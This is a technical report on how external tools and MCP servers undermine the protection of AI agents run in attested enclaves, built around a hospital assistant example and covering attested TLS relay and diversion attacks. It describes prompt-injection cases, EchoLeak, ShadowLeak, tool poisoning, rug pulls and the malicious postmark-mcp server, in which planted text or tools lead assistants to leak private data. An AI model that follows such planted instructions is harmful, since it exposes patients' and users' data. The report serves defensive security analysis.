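# External tools and tool servers in attested AI services: how they break the trust boundary and what can be done

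## What attestation proves about an AI agent, and where a tool call leaves it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps and calls other programs, known as tools. Tools search the web, query databases, do arithmetic or book appointments. A tool can be a few lines of code next to the model or a service that another company runs on another continent.

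Some providers run the model and the agent's own code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a region of a computer whose memory neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can read or change. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reviews six such platforms from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia. Some protect a single process and others a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large models. These differences matter little for the question of tools, so "enclave" here refers to all of them. Consumer products also use enclaves. Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) lists AMD and Nvidia hardware of this kind as the basis of the app's AI features.

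An attested AI service can use remote attestation to give its customers evidence of which code handles their data. That evidence covers the code inside the enclave, but many tools run elsewhere, and when the model calls one of them, the call carries data out of the enclave.

### What the hardware signs

When a machine loads an enclave, the platform computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the enclave's code and configuration. Changing a single byte of either produces a different hash. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the evidence, and the relying party is whoever uses it to decide whether to hand over data or accept a result. These terms come from *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force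 published in 2023. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to a machine unless it has confirmed that the machine is in a good state.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) divides the relying party's job into three checks. The relying party verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, which shows that the statement came from genuine hardware. It compares the measurement with a reference value, a hash it has already decided to accept. It also checks that the statement contains a random number it chose, which prevents anyone from reusing old evidence. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an enclave can also include the public key of its encrypted connection in the signed statement, which ties the evidence to the connection in use. Without that link, an attacker could relay valid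 evidence from an enclave while holding the conversation on a different machine.

If every check passes, the relying party knows that an enclave on genuine hardware started with this code and this configuration, and that its connection ends inside that enclave. If the provider swapped in a version of the program that logs every prompt, the hash would change, and a customer who checks it would refuse to connect.

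But a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. When the source code is secret, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026), a verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE." The hash becomes informative once somebody has read the source and can rebuild it to get the same value, though the reader may still miss flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities, found before launch, that undermined the feature's privacy model. Meta has patched them all. The auditors' general lesson was that any input left out of the measurement can create a vulnerability.

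*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) notes that attestation also assumes an adversary without physical possession of the machine. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems using a device on the memory bus that cost less than $1,000. An enclave therefore protects a customer well against a rogue administrator, but less well against a determined cloud company with physical access to the hardware.

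The measurement covers only what the enclave loaded at the start, but an agent's behaviour depends heavily on text that arrives afterwards. The program logic of an ordinary web service is fixed code, whereas data can steer an agent's control logic, as Forough and colleagues observe. Two agents with identical measurements can act in opposite ways because one has read a web page that the other has not.

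### A hospital assistant with three tools

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise patient records. The model and the agent code run in one enclave on rented cloud machines, and the hospital's software checks the attestation before it sends any record. The assistant has three tools. The first, a small dose calculator program, runs in the same enclave. The second, a calendar server, books follow-up appointments. A scheduling company operates it and could in principle move it into its own enclave. The third is web search, which doctors want for recent guidance on drugs.

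The assistant reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that is now close to universal. In July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application around the model. It contains clients, each connected to exactly one server. Servers offer the tools and can be local processes or remote services.

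A client sends `tools/list` to ask a server what tools it offers, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so text that the tool's provider wrote enters the model's context before any tool call.

One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. The host is meant to keep the history and pass on only what a call needs. In practice the model selects what to send, and it can put an entire patient record in a free-text argument. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentBound* that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves the application to enforce safety.

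The Model Context Protocol release of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the session number that tied a client to one running copy of a server. Every request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server behind an ordinary load balancer can respond. This makes large services cheaper to run, but a client that has verified one machine cannot assume that its next request will reach the same one. Siddique argues that attestation evidence should therefore travel with each call.

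The same release tightened authorization, the rules for which client may call which server. Authorization is separate from attestation. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) stresses that a valid permission under OAuth, the usual web standard for granting access, does not show that the expected program will carry out the call.

### One web search, step by step

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant whether new kidney results mean a patient needs a lower dose of blood thinner, and whether there is recent guidance. The model decides to search the web. Assume for now that an ordinary search company runs the search tool as an MCP server.

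| Step | What happens | Where the data is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt | The hospital's software encrypts the question and the record; the enclave decrypts them | Inside the boundary |
| 2. Model | The model reads both and writes a tool request: the tool's name and a search query | Inside |
| 3. Tool client | The MCP client wraps the request in a `tools/call` message | Inside |
| 4. Network | The message travels over an encrypted TLS connection | Outside, unreadable in transit |
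| 5. Tool server | The server decrypts the query, runs the search and may pass the query to other companies | Outside and readable |
| 6. Return | The results travel back over the same kind of connection | Outside, unreadable in transit |
| 7. Context | The client adds the results to the model's context, next to the patient record | Inside, but of outside origin |

The trust boundary, which separates components with attested code from everything else, lies between steps 3 and 4. The message stays confidential across the network, but that confidentiality ends at step 5. TLS, the encryption used by ordinary secure websites, stops anyone on the path from reading or changing the message, and the server's certificate authenticates its domain name. The certificate doesn't show what software is running behind that name, which attested TLS tries to do.

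Even at step 4, whoever runs the network can see the destination, time and size of each message. Tinfoil, which sells AI inference in enclaves, concedes in *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026) that it has so few users that someone who could compel both Tinfoil and its search provider could match queries to users by timing.

At step 7, the results are back inside the enclave, where nobody outside can alter them. If they were false when they arrived, the enclave protects them just as well. If the hospital verified the attestation again at this point, the check would still pass because the approved code is running, even though that code is working from a made-up dosing table.

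The sequence repeats in the standard loop that Bühler and colleagues describe, where the program around the model carries out each requested call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again until it produces a final answer. One question from the doctor may therefore lead to many calls across the boundary, and the model writes each new query with the record and all earlier results in its context.

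### Four places where a tool can run

The dose calculator runs in the same enclave as the model, so steps 4 to 6 don't apply. The measurement includes its code, and the kidney results it needs stay inside the enclave. But the patient record is in that enclave too. Bühler and colleagues report that many MCP servers run as local processes with all the operating-system privileges of the agent that started them. A carelessly written calculator could read every record in the enclave, so the hospital has to examine its code as closely as the agent's.

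If the scheduling company moves the calendar server into its own attested enclave, the assistant becomes a relying party and needs a reference value for the calendar's code before it sends a patient's name. Someone has to supply that value and replace it whenever the company updates the code. The assistant's own attestation does not provide this value. Forough and colleagues make the general point that a boundary drawn around one component does not automatically extend to the rest of the pipeline.

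The calendar could instead stay on an ordinary third-party server. Staff at the company that runs it, and at its cloud provider, can then read anything the server receives. The hospital relies on its contract, the law and the company's reputation. These may be enough to protect an appointment time, but not a diagnosis that the model has copied into the "notes" field.

A general search or fetch tool gives an agent access to the open web. With a fetch tool, the model chooses the address at run time, so nobody can list the destinations in advance, and the address itself can carry data out. Anyone who can publish a web page can also write text that ends up in the model's context.

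Some tools run partly inside an attested enclave and partly outside it. Tinfoil runs its search tool as an MCP server inside an attested enclave, which a client can verify before connecting. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the server then sends each query to Exa, an outside search company. Even if a hospital checked every signature, Exa would receive its query in readable form, and Tinfoil relies on an agreement that Exa will not store it. Tinfoil writes that it "cannot promise protections beyond legal frameworks and careful prompting" for this part of the service, in contrast to its claims for the model itself.

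The risk to the patient therefore depends on the tool's reach, meaning every place where data given to the tool can end up, not only the first machine that receives it. A dose calculator with an unrestricted network connection would have as wide a reach as web search, whether or not the measurement included it.

### Two harms and three parties who can cause them

Tools expose the hospital to disclosure, where patient data reaches someone who should not have it, and to alteration, where someone changes a tool's input or output and the assistant gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action.

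An agent can disclose personal data through a tool call without any attacker. Tinfoil ran its search agent over 8,976 user turns from customer-support conversations. The agent wrote a search query in 1,955 of them (22 per cent), and a filter flagged 55 of the queries (3 per cent) for personal data, including bank account and passport numbers. Most of the flagged queries came from users who had asked the assistant to verify such a number. The 3 per cent rate may understate the risk in a hospital, because the conversations were not medical and the filter looks for identifiers. An unusual combination of age, town and illness can identify a patient without one. The filter also allows names on their own, according to Tinfoil's documentation.

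One possible attacker is the infrastructure operator, the company or administrator in charge of the machines. Attestation was designed to protect against this attacker, and it does so for the assistant's own enclave. It does not protect an ordinary calendar server, whose operator can read bookings or quietly change a date.

The tool provider is in an easier position because it receives the arguments in readable form and decides what to send back. Harm can follow even if the provider isn't malicious, since an intruder can break into its systems or a court can order access to them.

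The third party is an outsider who controls no machine in the chain but plants text where the assistant will read it. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. For the hospital, the planted text might be a web page with a wrong maximum dose. It might also be an instruction to put the patient's history into the model's next search query, in which case altering what the model reads would cause it to disclose private data.

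Tinfoil plays down this risk for its own service, and argues in its post that Exa returns reputable sources. This argument is weak, since reputable sites also carry text that strangers wrote, and Tinfoil's documentation now describes an optional filter that drops pages containing such instructions.

Running the calendar server in an enclave would shut out its infrastructure operator. If the scheduling company published its code, the hospital could also inspect that code and check that the server is running it. The enclave would not protect against planted text, because an attested server running the approved code would still deliver a page containing such text.

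## How an external tool server can leak or alter data

A tool server can leak or falsify the hospital's data in five ways, and the assistant's attestation stays valid in all of them. In some, the tool's provider or an impostor wrote the tool to steal data. In others, an outsider breaks into a legitimate tool or plants text that the tool then delivers.

### The call itself hands over the data

Every tool call deliberately sends data out. To book a follow-up appointment, the calendar server needs a name, a date and perhaps a reason for the visit, and the model may send more than that. The server's operator can then log the data, sell it or lose it to an intruder. None of this affects the assistant's attestation, because the approved code is meant to send that data.

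Outsiders can rarely see whether a company sells the data it receives, but they can test how well its servers block unauthorised users. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines. It sent each one an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55 per cent) let anyone use their tools without a password, key or login.

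That share overstates the danger to real data, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. In one exception, a company had connected its customer-management system to an MCP server for internal use and mistakenly left out authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for login and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaw involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with a server. The program tells the server where to send login codes, and 114 of the 119 servers accepted any address. An attacker can therefore register a program with an address they control and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approves the request, the server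 sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the victim's account.

The 119 servers are not a fair sample of MCP servers. The researchers started from 1,118 that advertised self-registration, then removed duplicates and any they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers are probably missing. The study also assumes that the servers are honest, so it measures how easily strangers can get into them and does not cover hostile servers.

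Zhou and colleagues blame the weaknesses partly on how fast MCP changed. Its first version, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. OAuth became the required framework in March 2025, and many developers seem to have built only the minimum needed to make connections work.

### The server returns a false answer

The calendar server might confirm an appointment it never booked. As with the made-up dosing table, the assistant's attestation still passes, because the measurement doesn't cover data that arrives later. Authenticating the server doesn't solve this, because a genuine server can send a wrong answer.

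An outsider can also change the data behind an honest server. Zhou and colleagues describe a server that lets AI tools create, edit and delete documents in a user's workspace. Two flaws in its login process together let an attacker take over a user's account. The attacker could then edit a document that the user's assistant would later read as genuine.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, examined the source code of 9,403 MCP servers collected from GitHub and seven public directories. They built a program that traces how each server uses cryptography. Only 720 servers contained cryptographic code, and 142 of those broke at least one of eight standard rules. That is 19.7 per cent of the servers with cryptographic code and 1.5 per cent of all the servers. The researchers confirmed all 142 cases by hand. They also found misuses in 5 of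 100 servers that the program had cleared, so the true number is somewhat higher.

The most common mistake was encryption without an integrity check, which lets someone alter an encrypted message without the recipient noticing. Yan and colleagues argue that developers write such code because MCP itself guarantees neither the authenticity nor the confidentiality of messages. A properly configured TLS connection provides both in transit, so the mistakes matter most for data that a server stores and for login tokens that it creates.

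A tool can also return a bad result without an attack. One server in the study offers an encryption tool that uses DES, an old cipher with keys so short that an attacker can try them all. If an assistant encrypted a patient's file with it, the file would only look protected. The model can also create a weakness by combining tools. Yan and colleagues describe one function that makes a key by cutting a password short and another that encrypts a file with whatever key it receives. Each looks reasonable alone, but a model asked to encrypt a file with a password may use them together and produce weak encryption. The measurement can't reveal this weakness because the combination doesn't exist until the model chooses it.

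Neither study measured how often servers return false answers. That would require comparing the answers with an independent source, which is harder than checking a login page or scanning code.

### Text from a tool steers the model

A tool's description and its results can contain instructions to collect data with one tool and send it out through another. Suppose the calendar's description contained an instruction to include the patient's latest test results in the model's next web search. The test results would leak through the search tool without ever reaching the calendar server.

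The assistant's attestation would remain valid, because the approved code is working as intended when it gives the model the text and carries out the model's calls. The hospital might have approved every tool in the chain.

In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 17 kinds of attack on three MCP platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. They ran each attack 15 times per platform. Tool poisoning, which puts hostile instructions in a tool's description, succeeded in all 45 runs.

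Instructions hidden in the content that a server returned succeeded less often, in 5 of 15 runs on Claude Desktop, 4 on Cursor and none on OpenAI's platform. These lower rates are weak evidence that the models resisted the instructions, because the platforms explicitly refused in only 2 of the 45 runs. The other 34 ended in neither success nor refusal, which the researchers attribute to unrelated technical problems. Newer models have replaced both of the named ones, so current rates may differ.

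The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory on servers they had built. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,899 real servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of them.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker steal data without a hostile tool. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which the research team Aim Labs discovered. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader, and Microsoft's filter for such attacks missed them. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer the employee's question, it put sensitive information in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load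 the image, which sent the information to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security rules permitted.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of such an attack causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". This slightly overstates the evidence, which is a working demonstration by researchers rather than a theft, since Microsoft reported no affected customers.

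The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Ravia's, called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. He argues that the risk arises whenever a system has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. The hospital's assistant meets all three conditions as soon as it can search the web.

If Copilot had run in an attested enclave, its attestation would have stayed valid throughout the attack, because Microsoft's own code retrieved the email and produced the answer.

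A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

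The hospital would have the same blind spot with an assistant in a cloud enclave. It could see its own network's connection to the assistant, but not the requests the assistant then makes to other services. The enclave also prevents the cloud company from inspecting the assistant's memory for signs of an attack.

### The tool changes after approval

The hospital approves a tool as it exists that day. A remote server can return a new description the next time the assistant sends `tools/list`, or its operator can install new code under the same name and address. The assistant's measurement stays the same because neither change touches the enclave. Even if the measurement includes a list of permitted tools, the altered tool still matches the list because its name is the same. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attack, often called a "rug pull", and it succeeded in 14 of 15 runs each on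 Claude Desktop and Cursor and in 11 of 15 on OpenAI's platform.

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in use. The server, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark and was distributed on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The assistant received only confirmation that each email had been sent.

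Other accounts support the main facts. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the change to the same version, citing Google's open-source security team. Postmark denied any involvement and confirmed that the package had copied users' emails to an external server.

The developer of the postmark-mcp package appears to have published its 15 harmless versions in about two days, so the long version history was no sign of a long record of good behaviour. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that he uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. These dates weaken the account given by both Koi and Postmark, in which he built up trust over 15 versions before releasing the malicious one.

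The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi cites 1,500 downloads a week, assumes 20 per cent led to active use, and estimates that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It presents this as a guess. Paubox, an email security company, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. The two download figures are compatible if the package was available for only a week or two, but neither measures how many people sent real email through version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

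Koi could find the extra line because users can inspect the code in npm packages, but the hospital can't inspect the code on a remote calendar server. If the server's operator added a line that copied every booking to another address, the hospital would see the same confirmations as before.

If the hospital had run postmark-mcp inside the assistant's enclave and included it in the measurement, version 1.0.16 would have produced a different hash. The hospital would then have had to decide whether to accept the update, and approving it without reading the code would have let the copying start. A tool can also avoid this check by fetching code after the enclave has started. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for enclave technology, warns in its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* that some package managers require no signatures on MCP packages and that servers may install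 further components each time they run. It concludes that vulnerable MCP connections ending inside an attested enclave put the confidentiality of the agent's whole workload at risk.

### An impostor takes the server's place

Postmark-mcp impersonated an official tool, as well as changing over time. According to Koi, the attacker copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark had not published its own MCP server there, so a developer who searched npm for one would have found only the fake.

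Yang and colleagues tested two forms of impersonation in their laboratory, giving a hostile server a name resembling a trusted server's and a hostile tool a name resembling a trusted tool's. Both succeeded in every run on all three platforms. These tests don't show how often impostors appear in practice, and the study by Zhou and colleagues can't either, because they assume honest servers.

The assistant's attestation can't reveal an impostor tool server, because it contains no evidence about the server the assistant connects to. OAuth doesn't prevent the attack either, since an impostor can accept any client's access token and read the arguments of the tool call. If a hospital employee enters the impostor's address in the assistant's settings, and those settings are part of the measurement, the attestation will confirm that the assistant is set to use that address but won't show that the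 address is wrong.

In a simpler kind of impersonation, someone on the network intercepts the connection to the genuine server. Yang and colleagues report that interception succeeded in every run on every platform, but add that such attacks need specific conditions. A client that checks the server's TLS certificate should detect an interceptor who lacks a valid one, but it won't detect an impostor with its own domain, because that server has a valid certificate for its own name.

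The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends running MCP servers in attested enclaves too, which it says would keep out unapproved servers and prevent anyone from poisoning tools or their configuration. This works against impostor servers and secret code changes if the assistant has a reference value for each server. It works against poisoned tool descriptions only if someone has read the descriptions before accepting that value. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which unmodified software retrieved hostile text in an ordinary email.

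## Attested TLS between the agent and a tool server

Suppose the scheduling company moves its calendar server into an enclave. The hospital's assistant can now ask for evidence about the calendar's code, but that evidence is useful only if it describes the machine that will receive the patient's name over the connection. Attested TLS is a family of protocols that try to bind the evidence to the connection, and researchers have recently found ways to break that binding.

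### What ordinary TLS proves

A TLS 1.3 connection opens with a handshake. The client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, the server picks y and sends g^y, and both compute g^xy, from which they derive encryption keys. An eavesdropper sees g^x and g^y, called key shares, but can't work out g^xy from them. The server also sends a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to the calendar's domain name. The server then signs the handshake, including both key shares, with the matching private key.

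The client learns from this that it shares keys with someone who holds the private key for that name, but it learns nothing about the software the server runs. Anyone who steals the certificate's private key can impersonate the server on new connections, although earlier conversations stay secret because each used a fresh x and y.

Attested TLS adds a hardware-signed report about the server's enclave. The report has a user-data field that software in the enclave can fill with any data. The hardware signs this field without interpreting it, and most designs use it to tie the report to a connection.

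### One booking over an attested connection

In a common design, the assistant's enclave acts as the client and books an appointment as follows.

1. When the calendar's enclave starts, its software generates a key pair, here called the connection key. The private half stays in the enclave's memory.
2. The assistant opens a connection and sends a challenge n, a random number it has never used before.
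3. The calendar's software computes H(n, pk), a hash of the challenge and its public connection key. It writes the hash into the user-data field and asks the processor for a signed report.
4. The server returns the report and signs the handshake with the private connection key, which shows that it holds that key.
5. The assistant appraises the evidence. It checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the measurement with its reference value for the calendar, and recomputes H(n, pk) from its own challenge and the public key it saw in the handshake.
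6. If everything matches, the assistant sends the `tools/call` message with the patient's name.

If the assistant sent the name before finishing step 5, a failed check could only inform the hospital of a leak.

A separate service, called a verifier, can appraise the evidence. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that supports two ways of doing this. In a "background check", the assistant forwards the evidence to a verifier that the hospital trusts. In the "passport" arrangement, the scheduling company obtains a signed verdict from a verifier beforehand and shows it to every client. The company can reuse the passport for any number of connections, which saves time, but the verdict may be hours or days old. The client lists the verifiers it will accept in its opening message,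 so the scheduling company can't just appoint its own.

The assistant can also attest itself to the calendar over the same connection. This mutual attestation would let the scheduling company refuse requests from unapproved agents, which protects the other patients in its database. It does little to protect the name the assistant is about to send. The company would also need a reference value for the assistant's code, just as the hospital needs one for the calendar's code.

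### Before, during or after the handshake

The five-step exchange before the booking produces its evidence during the handshake. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts attested TLS protocols by whether they attest before, during or after the handshake.

Intel's RA-TLS prepares its evidence before any client connects. It places the enclave's report in an extension field of a standard certificate (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026, *PRA-TLS*). One report can serve many clients, so connections are quick to set up. But because the enclave produces the report before any client sends a challenge, the report can't contain that challenge, and a client can't be sure that the report describes the enclave's present state.

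Attestation during the handshake solves the freshness problem but requires a hardware signature for each new connection. Sheffer and colleagues favour it because the TLS software handles all of the attestation, so applications hardly need to change and can get the other machine's state as soon as the connection opens.

In the third approach, the evidence travels over the encrypted connection after an ordinary TLS handshake finishes. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) builds this on an existing TLS feature that lets either end present further credentials after the handshake. Both ends can derive a value from the finished handshake that an outsider can't compute, and the evidence can include that value. The server can repeat the attestation during a long connection.

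The drawback is extra work for applications. Another IETF draft notes that the underlying standard leaves each application protocol to define how it carries credential requests, replies and errors. MCP would need such rules, and every MCP client would have to hold back its tool calls until the check had passed. Most software treats an open TLS connection as ready for use, so a client that did not wait would send the patient's name before the check.

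### Diversion to another machine with the same code

A measurement identifies software, and anyone with a copy of that software can run it. If the scheduling company publishes its code so that hospitals can inspect it, an attacker can load the same code into an enclave on his own machine and get genuine evidence with the same measurement.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) uses formal analysis to show a weakness in RA-TLS and in TLS-a, an IETF proposal. Both protocols send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the client never checks the server's name. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in an enclave. The paper concludes that one compromised enclave anywhere could break the security of every such connection.

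Redirecting traffic to an uncompromised enclave wouldn't reveal the patient's name, since the code there would protect it as well as the calendar's own machine does. So the attacker needs both the ability to redirect traffic and a machine whose enclave he can compromise.

One fix is to check the server's name as well. Sheffer and colleagues recommend that ordinary applications combine attestation with certificates from a recognised authority. The attacker would then also need the private key for the calendar's domain. Several attested TLS designs keep the ordinary certificate, so Sardar, Moustafa and Aura's claim that no attested TLS protocol verifies the server's identity is too broad for the field as a whole.

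### Relay with a stolen key

The relay attack works even against a server whose evidence contains its connection key. Suppose an attacker has copied the calendar's private connection key and sits on the network between the calendar and the assistant. When the assistant opens a connection, the attacker answers with his own key share and passes the assistant's challenge to the real calendar. The calendar returns a fresh report containing H(n, pk). The attacker forwards the report and signs his own handshake with the stolen key.

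Every check in step 5 passes, but the assistant now shares encryption keys with the attacker. The attacker reads the booking, sends it to the real calendar over a separate connection and returns the genuine confirmation. Neither the hospital nor the scheduling company sees anything unusual. In a weaker design whose report contains only the challenge, the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake in progress and found that all seven failed. These included tying it to the client's challenge, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network but can't break the cryptography.

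Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, distinguishes three strengths of binding that help explain this result. Evidence can be tied to g^xy, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt application data, and each binding is stronger than the one before. The application keys depend on every handshake message up to the server's last one, so evidence that the server sends earlier can't be tied to them.

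*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database entry for this flaw, concerns Cocos AI, a system for running AI inside enclaves. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 were vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware, and a complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the flaw. An attacker could extract the key through physical access, side channels or flaws in how processors execute instructions ahead of time. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. The suggested precautions were current firmware, stricter checks on the evidence and mutual attestation with certificates, but none of these removes the flaw.

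Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list other affected software, including products from Edgeless Systems and Privasys and an implementation that the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group had adopted. The group's code was archived in July, and in September Privasys switched to performing attestation after the handshake. The researchers say Edgeless's Contrast and Meta's AI remain vulnerable. Edgeless has published an advisory on relay attacks, but the researchers' timeline shows no acknowledgement from Meta.

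The flaw's severity depends on how hard the key is to steal. An attacker who can copy a private key out of an enclave might also be able to read the patient's name there, but the key also lets him impersonate the machine from elsewhere for as long as the key stays in use. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10, which assumes local access and a difficult attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point out that an attacker might not need to steal the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success, and an enclave that generated its key from them might have a predictable one. They don't claim that this happened to any attested TLS product.

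The draft overstates the case in places. It compares the score of 7.5 with those of other attacks on enclaves, several of which score lower or have no entry, and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. But a missing score doesn't mean an attack is less severe, and a physical attack such as TEE.fail is one way to get the key that the relay requires. Two of the three critical advisories it lists concern different mistakes. Cocos AI could accept AMD evidence with an empty user-data field, and Edgeless's policy generator missed some substitutions of one software image for another. These errors also matter to a hospital, since a sound protocol doesn't protect it if the client skips one of the checks.

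### Two conditions for a substitute endpoint

Diversion and relay have the same outcome, which Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call an endpoint-substitution relay. The client accepts an endpoint and sends it a secret request p, and the attacker recovers p while the genuine service supplies the answer. With ∧ for "and", a disclosure of this kind requires

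Accept ∧ Send(p) ∧ Recover(p).

They give two sets of resources, each sufficient for the attack:

- T ∧ R ⇒ substitution
- T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⇒ substitution

T is the ability to pass the client's identity check, usually by holding the certificate's private key. R is access to a running enclave that the client's policy accepts and whose incoming requests the attacker can read. R₀ is an ordinary computer with no enclave. B is a copy of the secret that the evidence endorses, such as the private connection key.

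The diversion attack requires T ∧ R. If the client doesn't check a name, the attacker can satisfy T with a made-up identity, so he needs only a suitable enclave. The relay attack requires T ∧ R₀ ∧ B, since the attacker works from an ordinary computer with a copied key. Some designs use the same private key for the certificate and the evidence. Anyone who steals that key has both T and B, so the attested connection is no safer against him than ordinary TLS.

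Gu and colleagues don't claim that these are the only ways to substitute an endpoint. A hospital can still use their comparison of existing designs to ask a supplier which secret the evidence endorses and how long that secret stays in use.

| Design | Secret that the evidence endorses | Does stealing the certificate key also give this secret? | Lifetime of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS, self-signed | Server's TLS signing key | No separate certificate key exists | Until the operator renews it |
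| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate | The same key that the certificate names | Yes | Long |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Key that decrypts requests | No | Until the operator renews it |
| TLS+RA | Server's secret y | No | One connection |
| TLSLatch | Server's secret y | No | One connection |

TLS+RA, a 2025 design, requires a modified TLS library. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to provide a similar link without changing applications, certificates or TLS software.

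### How TLSLatch works and what it costs

TLSLatch attests the server's key share for the current connection, Y = g^y. The user-data field contains

b = H(server role, group, Y),

where "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange. A program inside the server's enclave watches outgoing handshakes, and it attests a share only if that share belongs to an active connection on the same machine. It never accepts a share that someone else hands it.

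On the client's machine, a gate lets the opening message through and then holds all further outgoing data. The client computes b from the Y it received and compares it with the evidence. If they match, the gate releases the held data and drops out of the path. Otherwise, it discards the data.

Suppose an attacker has the certificate's private key but nothing from inside the enclave. If he offers his own key share, he has no evidence for it, because the enclave attests only shares it generated. If he forwards the enclave's share, the evidence matches, but he can't derive the encryption keys without y. Gu and colleagues use this to prove that his chance of recovering a random ℓ-bit secret is at most negligibly more than 2^−ℓ, the chance of guessing it. The proof assumes that nobody can forge evidence and that y never leaves the enclave. It also covers only full handshakes, so the client has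 to disable TLS session resumption.

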